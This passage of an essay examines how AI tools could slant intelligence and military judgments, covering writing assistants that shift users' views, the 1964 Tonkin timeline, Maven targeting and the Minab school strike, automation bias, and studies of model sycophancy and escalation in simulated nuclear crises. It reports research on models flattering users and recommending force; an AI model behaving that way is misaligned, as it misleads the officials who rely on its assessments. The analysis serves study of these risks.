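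Before reading it, the analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an attack, or odds of 1/9. The launchers' departure is twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The leave order and the driver's story are each three times as likely. The absence of a call-up is one third as likely if an attack is coming, and the hospitals not moving is half as likely. For simplicity, we treat the five items as independent.

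The table shows what a reader who weighed the evidence in the same way would conclude from each of three one-sentence summaries.

| Summary | Odds | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the missile launchers have left their base, the army has canceled the crews' leave, and a ministry source has heard that the crews took live warheads. | 1/9 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 2 | 67% (likely) |
| Most of the missile launchers have left their base, the army has canceled the crews' leave, and a ministry source has heard that the crews took live warheads, but there is no sign of a reserve call-up and the field hospitals have not moved. | 1/9 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 | 25% (unlikely) |
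| Most of the missile launchers have left their base, but there is no sign of a reserve call-up and the field hospitals have not moved. | 1/9 × 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/27 | 4% (almost no chance) |

A fact-checker would pass all three, because each clause matches something in the paragraph. The 25 percent summary is the fairest because it uses all the evidence, but it is 44 words long. An editor with a 30-word limit would have to shorten it, and could turn it into either of the others by deleting a few clauses.

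The summaries would probably also pass a check for overstated certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judging summaries. Six of its questions are about certainty, such as whether a summary drops words like "may" and whether it turns a speculative idea into a fact. These would catch an outright statement that the crews had taken live warheads, but the summaries that mention the warheads say only that a source "has heard" about them.

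An agency could test a drafting tool on 50 papers by having one group of analysts read only the tool's summaries and another group read the full evidence. Both groups would estimate the probability of the threat each paper assesses. If the summary readers gave higher estimates for most of the papers, the tool would probably be slanted toward alarm, even if nobody could find a false sentence in its summaries.

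### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Although the analyst can always edit or reject an AI draft, experiments with writing assistants suggest that reading a suggestion can change what people think even if they don't use it.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that argued for one side. Those who did were twice as likely as people writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. Their answers to a later survey also moved toward the assistant's position.

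Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments, published in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants in total. Some participants wrote short essays on political questions, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, with an assistant that the researchers had biased toward one answer. On a five-point scale, these participants ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who hadn't seen its suggestions. The shift also occurred among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of those who had AI help called it "reasonable and balanced", and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

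*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens, using replayed writing sessions with 19 participants and the logs of 1,291 sessions. The AI assistant offered text whenever a writer paused, typically for about two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say next. Writers then judged the suggestion instead of developing their own ideas. Topics the assistant suggested were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

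An analyst who has followed a country's missile forces for ten years should be harder to influence than someone with a casual opinion about social media. The researchers also made their assistants openly one-sided, which an agency would presumably try to avoid. But analysts often judge ambiguous evidence about unfamiliar events. If an analyst types "The launchers' departure" and pauses, an assistant could suggest "indicates preparations for a strike" or "may be part of an exercise". The analyst might reject either phrase and still spend the next paragraph discussing it.

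In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University calls generative AI, the kind that writes text, a "co-author of analytic reasoning". She argues that earlier technology mostly gave analysts more data and faster processing, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can also propose hypotheses and frame the problem, and can do so again at every revision. An analyst short of time may accept its reasoning uncritically, and junior analysts may have fewer of the discussions with mentors that teach them judgment.

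Pfaff's article is an essay, not an experiment, and parts of it are weak. She claims that AI cannot think, partly on the basis of language models' answers to questions about themselves. But the writing experiments support her main argument, which doesn't depend on that claim. Participants took up the assistant's topics and moved toward its views without noticing its influence.

She recommends training analysts in AI's limitations, protecting dissent, using several models and keeping audit logs. She also wants analysts to separate the AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used. This would help reviewers, but it could miss the influence that the 2026 experiments found. An analyst who rejected every suggestion would have no AI text to label, yet might still have moved toward the AI's view. A log of everything the tool suggested, including what the analyst rejected,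 would give reviewers more evidence.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Analysts could likewise write their key judgments before opening the AI's draft. If the agency kept the analyst's original version, a reviewer could see which conclusions changed after the analyst read the AI's draft and ask what evidence justified each change.

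## Deadlines and the time left for human review

Writing key judgments before opening an AI's draft, retranslating a sample of intercepts, and reading the reports that a search tool rejected all take time. When a war may be about to start, officials often have little time for such checks, or believe they have little.

### 4 August 1964, hour by hour

The Gulf of Tonkin was 12 hours ahead of Washington, so the supposed night battle took place during the American morning. The Washington times below come from the U.S. Naval Institute's account.

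| Washington time | What happened | Check that officials skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Before 08:40 | The Phu Bai listening post warns of a possible attack | Getting a second translation of the intercepted order |
| 08:40 | The *Maddox* reports unidentified vessels, and about three hours of maneuvering and firing follow | Confirming the contacts by sight |
| 13:27 | Captain Herrick's message of doubt arrives | The complete evaluation he suggests |
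| 14:48 | Herrick calls the original ambush genuine but can't estimate how many boats took part | Reconciling his two messages |
| 16:08 | McNamara phones Admiral Sharp, who advises holding any strike order until there is a "definite indication" | Asking the pilot who flew over the ships what he saw |
| 17:23 | Sharp tells the Pentagon that a new intercept settles the matter | Reading the Vietnamese and finding out which day it described |
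| Around this time | McNamara takes the intercept as proof, and the strike goes ahead | Asking the *Maddox*'s intercept team for evidence |
| 23:36 | Johnson announces the retaliation on television | |

The pilot, Commander James Stockdale, flew low beside the destroyers for more than 90 minutes and saw no boats. The Naval Institute's account of that afternoon's calls does not mention anyone asking about him.

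McNamara rightly asked Sharp whether there might have been no attack at all. Sharp thought this slightly possible and wanted to wait. But the wait lasted only 75 minutes and ended because of an intercept that nobody had examined properly. By then San Miguel had probably sent out its translation about refueling.

There might have been time for a proper check that same evening. When the NSA asked the *Maddox*'s intercept team for proof two days later, the team took less than five hours to reply that it had none. If someone had asked at 17:23, the answer could have arrived by about 22:20, more than an hour before Johnson's broadcast. The carrier aircraft would have had to wait for that answer.

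Nothing at sea seems to have required a strike that night, since the destroyers had already broken off. The Naval Institute's account attributes the haste to Johnson's worries about the coming election. Delay would also have mattered to any president, because a reprisal looks less like a reply the longer it takes.

Some officials were already discussing North Vietnam's motives. When Johnson asked his advisers that day whether North Vietnam wanted a war, CIA director John McCone said it was reacting defensively to attacks on its islands. He was explaining a second attack that hadn't happened, though his explanation made sense for the real attack on 2 August.

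### Nineteen days in 2002

The drafters of the Iraq estimate had far longer, though still much less than the usual three to six months. According to the Senate committee's report, the CIA's director ordered the estimate on 12 September 2002. The agencies received a draft on 23 September and spent one day, 25 September, meeting to argue over it. A revised draft went out the next day, and the agencies' leaders approved the final text on the morning of 1 October.

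Analysts therefore had about two days to read a long draft on several kinds of weapons before their only full meeting about it. The schedule also left no time for outside experts. The National Intelligence Council's vice chairman told the committee that having four of the council's officers work on the estimate amounted to a sort of peer review. But those officers were poorly placed to question the document's assumptions because they were helping to produce it.

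More time would probably have helped less than in 1964, because three more months of discussing old evidence might only have made the analysts more confident. Consulting an outside rocket specialist might have changed the section on the aluminum tubes, and interviewing Curveball might have changed the section on mobile plants. Both steps would have taken time, but someone would also have had to request them.

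### Whether AI frees time for checking

AI could give reviewers more time by doing routine work faster. An article in The Cipher Brief describes an NSA program that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that analysts can concentrate on the relevant intercepts among millions. If a linguist could cut translation from six hours a day to one, they could spend the other five comparing doubtful passages with the original recordings.

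Whether that happens depends on what managers do with the five hours. They could ask for more reports, or give the linguist a second country to cover. The Cipher Brief's article says an analyst may now get a machine's findings in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to comment or for someone to validate the sources. This makes the human steps look slow, though they may take no longer than before. The article warns that faster collection and analysis can overwhelm the later steps. It also says some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

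The article presents a model for the future in which a commander or ambassador questions an AI system and receives a "validated assessment" in the 30 minutes before a meeting. It doesn't explain who would validate the assessment in that time. A person could perhaps check a few of its sources, but probably couldn't get another agency's view.

The pressure may also change how analysts think. Edmondson, a senior analyst in the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* (*Studies in Intelligence*, September 2026) that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, and that over time this makes it harder for analysts to seek a deeper understanding or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Edmondson says that nobody intends this and that it rarely produces an immediate error.

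That last point makes the argument hard to test, because an agency that counted mistakes might see no change for years. Edmondson wants analysts to explicitly choose a "posture", which presumably means deciding whether a task calls for a quick reading or a slower judgment. Labeling products that way would at least warn readers when a paper was written in twenty minutes.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

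*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces, with help from the AI-based Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by the US military in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

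These are rates of bombing, so reviewers may have had much longer than 86 seconds for each target. Buildings don't move, so planners can examine them months before a war. Central Command reviewed targets before the attack, according to The Decoder. Reviewers have less time once a war has started and new targets keep arriving. Klare writes that Maven can use the damage reports from one round of strikes to produce new target lists within minutes.

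Maven also removed some chances for people to notice a problem. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that commanders used to consult eight or nine systems and now have one picture in which they can click to choose a target and a weapon. This must save a lot of effort, but an officer looking at nine systems might have seen that two of them labeled the same building differently, whereas a combined picture may show only one label.

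By July, Central Command's leader had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the short time for reviewing targets meant "mistakes will be made".

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, 28 February, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood in the same walled compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the building had been part of the base until it was converted into a school more than a decade earlier. Teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children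 when the missiles hit.

The most careful count of the dead comes from Airwars, a research group in London that identified 157 victims by name. Of these, 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults. Airwars thinks the total could be as high as 168. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March. Some of the higher totals may come from confusion over Iranian state media's figure of 168. The Associated Press reports it as the total number of dead, while CNN reports it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults.

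The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by 26 November, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous officials. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible, and later said that a mistake or old intelligence was possible. But Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military's own first assessments had pointed within a week to an American strike.

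The error began years before anyone chose the target. In 2019 an analyst recorded in a digital tool that the building had changed, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The Decoder, which relays this account from the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that the database dates from the 1980s, that it still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late.

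A second chance to catch the mistake came just before the war. Cohen reports that databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply enough targets for the opening of the war. If this is right, the analyst's missing note only partly explains the mistake, because the commanders had reason to know that their information about the building was old, even if they did not know it was a school.

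Specialists can also check the intelligence behind a target, in an optional step called target vetting. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone did this for the Minab site. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Accounts conflict on AI's part in the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Officials also told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Klare calls AI's role unclear, yet writes that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor mentions media reports of "over-reliance on AI".

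These accounts may be compatible. Losing a note in 2019 did not require AI, and a human planner using the same database would also have found a naval facility listed. But if Maven drew on that database, it would have passed on the mistake, perhaps alongside thousands of correct entries that made the mistake look equally reliable. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchecked assumptions.

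AI might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts now recommend using a program to compare every proposed target with public maps and flag any building marked as a school. According to Lawfare, a Pentagon plan from August 2022 already included instructions to use AI to reduce the risk to civilians. Lewis says that militaries don't get such features because they rarely ask developers for them.

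People who might have checked the list by hand had also lost their jobs. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts under Defense Secretary Hegseth stopped the center's work on lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. He said the list was already well known to be out of date. With that work stopped, an automatic comparison would have had fewer reliable records to use.

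People under time pressure made terrible mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. A good automated warning might have helped that crew if they had learned when to believe it.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could further shorten an already short review. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality".

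Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the best-known experiment on this in national security, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew a lot.

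If an agency gives chatbots to everyone and then offers a short training course, the course might bring mildly distrustful employees to the level of AI knowledge at which participants overtrusted most. But the participants were members of the public, and their expertise was in AI, not in aircraft, so an analyst who has studied one air force for ten years may behave differently.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes a later pair of experiments with more than 500 participants. They looked briefly at images, decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. The participants had seen the evidence and made their own decision before the robot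 advised them, an order that would normally protect an analyst from an AI's influence.

The images were hard to make out, and participants could not look at them again, whereas real analysts can often reopen a file. Neither study was designed to compare people with and without tight deadlines, so neither can show how much an extra five minutes would reduce overtrust. Time pressure probably increases overtrust, since accepting the advice is the quickest way to finish.

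Extra review time also helps little if the screen doesn't show the fault. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend that commanders ask how often someone updates the data behind an AI system, and note that people can't always see when a system is performing worse because conditions have changed. A careful officer could have studied the Minab entry for an hour and still seen a naval base, unless they asked for a recent photograph.

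### Fifty-four seconds an item

Suppose three analysts have two hours to review 400 items that a program has flagged, such as intercepts that may point to an attack. Together they have six hours of review time, or 54 seconds per item.

An analyst can read a short English summary in 54 seconds and notice if it makes no sense. A fuller check would mean opening the original, looking up the source and searching for a report that supports the opposite conclusion. If that takes five minutes, the analysts can divide their time in several ways.

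| Approach | Items that get a full check |
|---|---|
| Spend 54 seconds on everything | 0 |
| Give five minutes to as many items as possible | 72 |
| Look at everything for 20 seconds, then spend five minutes on the doubtful items | 45 |
| Have two analysts separately spend five minutes on each item | 36 |

To give all 400 items a full check in two hours, the agency would need 17 analysts.

If the program chooses which 72 items are checked, it also determines which 328 are not. A random choice is safer. If 20 of the 400 items were wrong and a full check always revealed the error, a random 72 would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one wrong item, but would catch fewer than four of the 20 on average. Finding even one would show that the batch has a problem, but that would help only if someone had the authority to hold back the other items while the analysts looked further.

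An AI assistant that fetched the originals and lined up the conflicting reports might cut a full check from five minutes to two. The three analysts could then check 180 items instead of 72. But if their managers responded by sending them 1,200 items, they would have 18 seconds for each, which is too short for a full check. The agency could still report a large gain in productivity and correctly say that every item had passed a human reviewer.

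A reviewer who spends 54 seconds on a translation or summary would usually miss a slant but would sometimes notice a random hallucination, such as a ship placed in a landlocked country. Hurried review may therefore remove obvious errors and leave a consistent slant in place.

### Waiting, and asking a second team

One remedy is a deliberate delay before certain decisions, as Sharp advised in 1964. Another is to have a second team examine the original evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion. The two work best together, since a delay is of little use unless someone re-examines the evidence during it, as officials did before the planned boarding of the Chinese ship.

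The harm from waiting for a review depends on what happens if the threat is real. Suppose a report has an 80 percent chance of being true, and a second team needs six hours and can detect three quarters of false reports. Waiting would prevent a mistaken attack in 15 percent of such cases (0.20 × 0.75) and delay a justified one in 80 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if a mistaken attack would do more than about five times as much harm as delaying a justified one by six hours (0.80 ÷ 0.15 = 5.3).

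The strikes of August 1964 could almost certainly have waited six hours. One of the main targets was an oil depot at Vinh, which would still have been there the next day. Waiting would have carried some risk, because ships might have dispersed or air defenses prepared. Such preparations can kill people, and the United States lost two aircraft in the raids. If the report had instead warned that missiles were about to launch, a six-hour delay could have led to the destruction of a city.

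Commanders can often protect their forces without waiting for proof. On the evening of 4 August, Herrick moved his ships farther out to sea to give them room to maneuver. If the warning was false, he lost little by moving. A rule could allow defensive moves like this immediately and require a second team's opinion only before an attack. The rule would need an exception for imminent danger, and people in a hurry would be tempted to use it. An enemy who learned of a fixed six-hour wait could also plan around it.

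The second team also has to be free to disagree. Cohen reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency usually conducts a standard review after an important strike, but that nobody had ordered one for Minab by early July. An official told CNN that the Pentagon's separate investigation had replaced it. Other sources said leaders feared a repeat of the year before, when the agency's review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president's claims of success. The White House was furious, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. His successor could reasonably conclude that it is safer to wait for someone to request a review.

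## Unintended slant from sycophancy and training

An official may wait for someone else to request an unwelcome review in order to protect a career. A language model doesn't have that motive, but its training can still make it sycophantic or give it a bias, such as a readiness to recommend force.

### How models learn to agree

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that models learn it from human ratings. A developer asks people to compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, then trains the model to write answers like the ones they chose. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even with users who are wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, one of its main models, because it had become too sycophantic.

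People seem to reward agreement less than this explanation suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of ratings for Meta. In the collection with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Raters often favored agreement when the user was right. But in one collection, agreeable answers had a 23-point advantage even when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter.

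Developers also use AI models as raters, and the grading instructions they give these models can accidentally reward agreement. The Meta researchers had Claude write instructions for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training with 20 such sets of instructions, a small model wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent after training with instructions that favored the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to produce an effect, so ordinary instructions may have a smaller one.

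Information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 to 2026 on about 3,300 messages from invented users. Without information about the user, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 to 48 percent. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. The user's profile raised the rate by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini but 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus, so an agency could avoid much of the problem by choosing its model carefully.

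An office chatbot that remembers an analyst's earlier papers has something like a profile of that analyst. The models also agreed more with users who seemed closed to disagreement, wrongly siding with them 34 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the most open users. An official already certain of a threat might therefore get the least correction.

Small changes in wording matter too. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Each decision had two reasonable options, and Parikh tested every model on both.

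| What the user wrote | How often models agreed |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | About 72% |

Newer models tend to agree less when a user adds "right?". Compared with the neutral question, it made OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 slightly more likely to agree, but made the recent GPT-6.1 Sol 28 points less likely. The plain statement "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, including those in which "right?" had lowered it most. Parikh suspects that the newer models may have learned to react to a type of phrase. A developer that tested only "right?" could wrongly conclude that it had fixed sycophancy.

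*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three models abandoned correct answers more often when a user repeated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user gave it once. An analyst who keeps pressing a view may eventually get a chatbot to agree without offering any new evidence.

Users can reduce sycophancy by asking instead of asserting. *SWAY* (2026) scored models on personal disputes, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. Claude Sonnet scored 0.14–0.20 when the user stated an opinion, but close to zero when the user put it as a question. Mistral's scores fell from 0.54–0.70 to 0.36–0.56. Telling models not to be sycophantic worked unevenly. Prompting them to reason through counterfactuals, presumably including how they would answer a user with the opposite view, brought most models' scores close to zero.

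### How a question becomes its own confirmation

Suppose a deputy national security adviser believes that a hostile country is about to attack, and asks an analyst how soon it could be ready. The analyst tells a chatbot, "I think they are preparing to attack. What evidence is there?" The chatbot searches for signs of preparation and finds that missile launchers have left their base and their crews' leave has been canceled. It replies that the evidence supports the analyst's view.

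The analyst writes that reporting indicates preparations for an attack. The analyst and the AI tool now appear to agree, and the deputy asks which targets the country would hit first. By then the analyst's paper is in the database, where the chatbot can find it and cite it in the next answer. The deputy's original suspicion is now presented as a finding, although nobody lied and each step was fairly reasonable.

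Sycophancy could make a chatbot's answer much weaker evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack is 20 percent, or odds of 1/4. If an analyst asks neutrally whether an adversary is preparing to attack, the chatbot answers "yes" in 80 percent of cases where an attack is coming and 20 percent of cases where it isn't. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the chance of an attack to 50 percent. But if the analyst first says they expect an attack, the chatbot answers "yes" in 90 percent of cases where one is coming and 60 percent of cases where it isn't. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises the chance to 27 percent.

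An analyst who doesn't know this will treat the answer as if the question had been neutral and report 50 percent. If the deputy's follow-up produces a second "yes" from the same evidence, and the analyst counts it as new information, the estimate rises to 80 percent, even though the evidence still supports only 27 percent.

An analyst may find it harder to disagree with a superior once the chatbot has agreed with that superior. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an exercise in which experts discussed a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. One participant compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. The exercise suggested that AI could reduce groupthink by challenging leaders' assumptions, but could increase it if people trusted the system too much.

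Whether the chatbot challenges the deputy may depend mostly on what the analyst asks it. "What would we expect to see if this were an exercise?" might have led it to mention that no reserves had been called up. An agency could have the tool answer the opposite question automatically and show both answers. If the agency also saved the analyst's exact words, a reviewer could tell whether the conclusion came from the tool or from the analyst's question.

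### Political pressure on human analysts

People also learn what their readers want to hear. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026), a Lawfare article by a former CIA analyst, distinguishes several ways officials politicize intelligence. One is to order a change or install leaders who will deliver the desired answer. In what Curlee calls indirect politicization, officials give no order but signal the answer they want through the questions they choose, the requests they repeat, and the people they agree to see. Curlee thinks the Nixon and Ford administrations hardened estimates of the Soviet arsenal in this way. She points out that analysts who give in to such pressure can tell themselves they were persuaded.

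Something close to this happens in the deputy's exchange with the analyst and the chatbot. The deputy asks only about readiness and targets, never about whether an attack is coming, so the questions indicate which answer would be welcome.

Analysts now also have reason to fear punishment. According to Curlee, the Trump administration fired the chair of the National Intelligence Council over an assessment of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The CIA's director retracted 19 finished products, citing objectivity. The administration has also revoked security clearances, which most intelligence officers and many contractors need to work. In August 2025 it published a list of 37 people who were to lose theirs. One of them, interviewed by Connecticut Public (2025), had held neither a government job nor a clearance in 2019, the year that seemed to concern the administration most. If analysts can't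 tell why someone was punished, they may avoid anything that could displease the administration.

Curlee writes that in July 2026 the White House released raw reporting to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election. The agencies had jointly concluded that China did not intend to try to affect the result. One CIA note in the release had no date, office, source descriptions or probability language. A president can declassify such a note, but an analyst who submitted it as finished intelligence would violate Directive 203.

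The administration says it is restoring objectivity. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference found real problems, including a rushed schedule, though she says the assessment's conclusions held up. She has a personal stake in the subject. PBS's *Ousted transgender CIA officer warns White House politics undermining U.S. intelligence* reports that she lost her job, which she attributes to who she is, not to her analysis.

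The firings and revocations are public, but their effect on what analysts write is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the warnings analysts decided not to send. Curlee says the White House seemed surprised by Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz. Analysts may have kept quiet, or officials may have ignored their warning.

An analyst's fear and a chatbot's sycophancy can reinforce each other. An analyst who is afraid to disagree has a reason to word a query so that the chatbot will support the expected answer, and can then cite the chatbot if that answer turns out to be wrong. Sycophancy is easier to test for in a model than in a person, because an agency can give a model the same evidence a thousand times with different opinions attached. But a person who gives in may remember their original judgment and later complain to the ombuds.

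The government has also made demands about AI tools, which Curlee's article on people doesn't discuss. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. The order doesn't demand support for a party, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. But a vendor that wants government contracts would have to guess what officials will consider neutral, much as an analyst guesses which conclusions are safe.

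### Do models lean toward force?

A model might also favor force regardless of who is asking. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarizes an influential 2024 wargame study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, one of five models played eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All the models escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings, was the worst. Training on human ratings, which is often blamed for sycophancy, may therefore have made the other models less warlike.

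Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now very old.

Newer tests show large differences between models. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote the scenarios with the company Scale AI, and they inserted different countries into each one to produce 66,473 questions. In a border dispute, for example, a model might have to choose between accepting an old treaty and sending troops into the disputed area.

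Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Given only two options, the first three models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes this difference between countries to the training data, though the technical paper says only that the training data could be the cause.

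The number of options also mattered. When a threat of force was available as a middle choice, Gemini usually picked it and no longer stood out as escalatory. An analyst who asks a chatbot only whether a country will attack or back down may get a more alarming answer than one who also mentions that the country might threaten force.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight newer models on nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

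This time, models recommended nuclear options least often for the United States, at about 10 percent, and most often for North Korea, at 31 percent. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because they used different models and choices, but together they make it hard to claim that models generally lean toward force. The difference between countries may not be a bias either, because some states rely on nuclear threats more than others.

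Many answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five answers. An analyst who asked only once could get an alarming answer by chance and mistake it for the model's consistent answer.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

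In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

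At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen attacks more severe.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a deadline:

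| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Typical peak on a scale to 1,000 | 175 | 900 |

These deadlines were part of the story, such as certain defeat after a given turn, and didn't give the model less time to think. The games with deadlines also had different plots, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot. But the contrast suggests that testing a model only on calm, open-ended questions could miss how it behaves in a crisis, when an intelligence agency would also use it.

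### Prompts, game rules and the analyst's job

Some of this aggression comes from the way researchers set up the tests. In Payne's games, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Some scenarios included a warning to the aggressor that the opportunity might not come again. A model that never offered concessions may simply have been playing to win, without any particular preference for war. Twenty-one games are also too few for precise estimates, as Payne acknowledges.

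In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises the only nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. Launching wins with no possibility of retaliation, so it is always the best move under the rules, and a recommendation to launch is weak evidence of what the model would advise in a real crisis. Even so, some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese, according to Jensen and colleagues' 2026 paper.

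Framing can make models escalate more or less. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, eight models escalated 10.7 percent of the time under neutral instructions and 28.6 percent when the instructions framed the situation around coercion. In Elbaum and Panter's version of the 2024 wargame, asking a small model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

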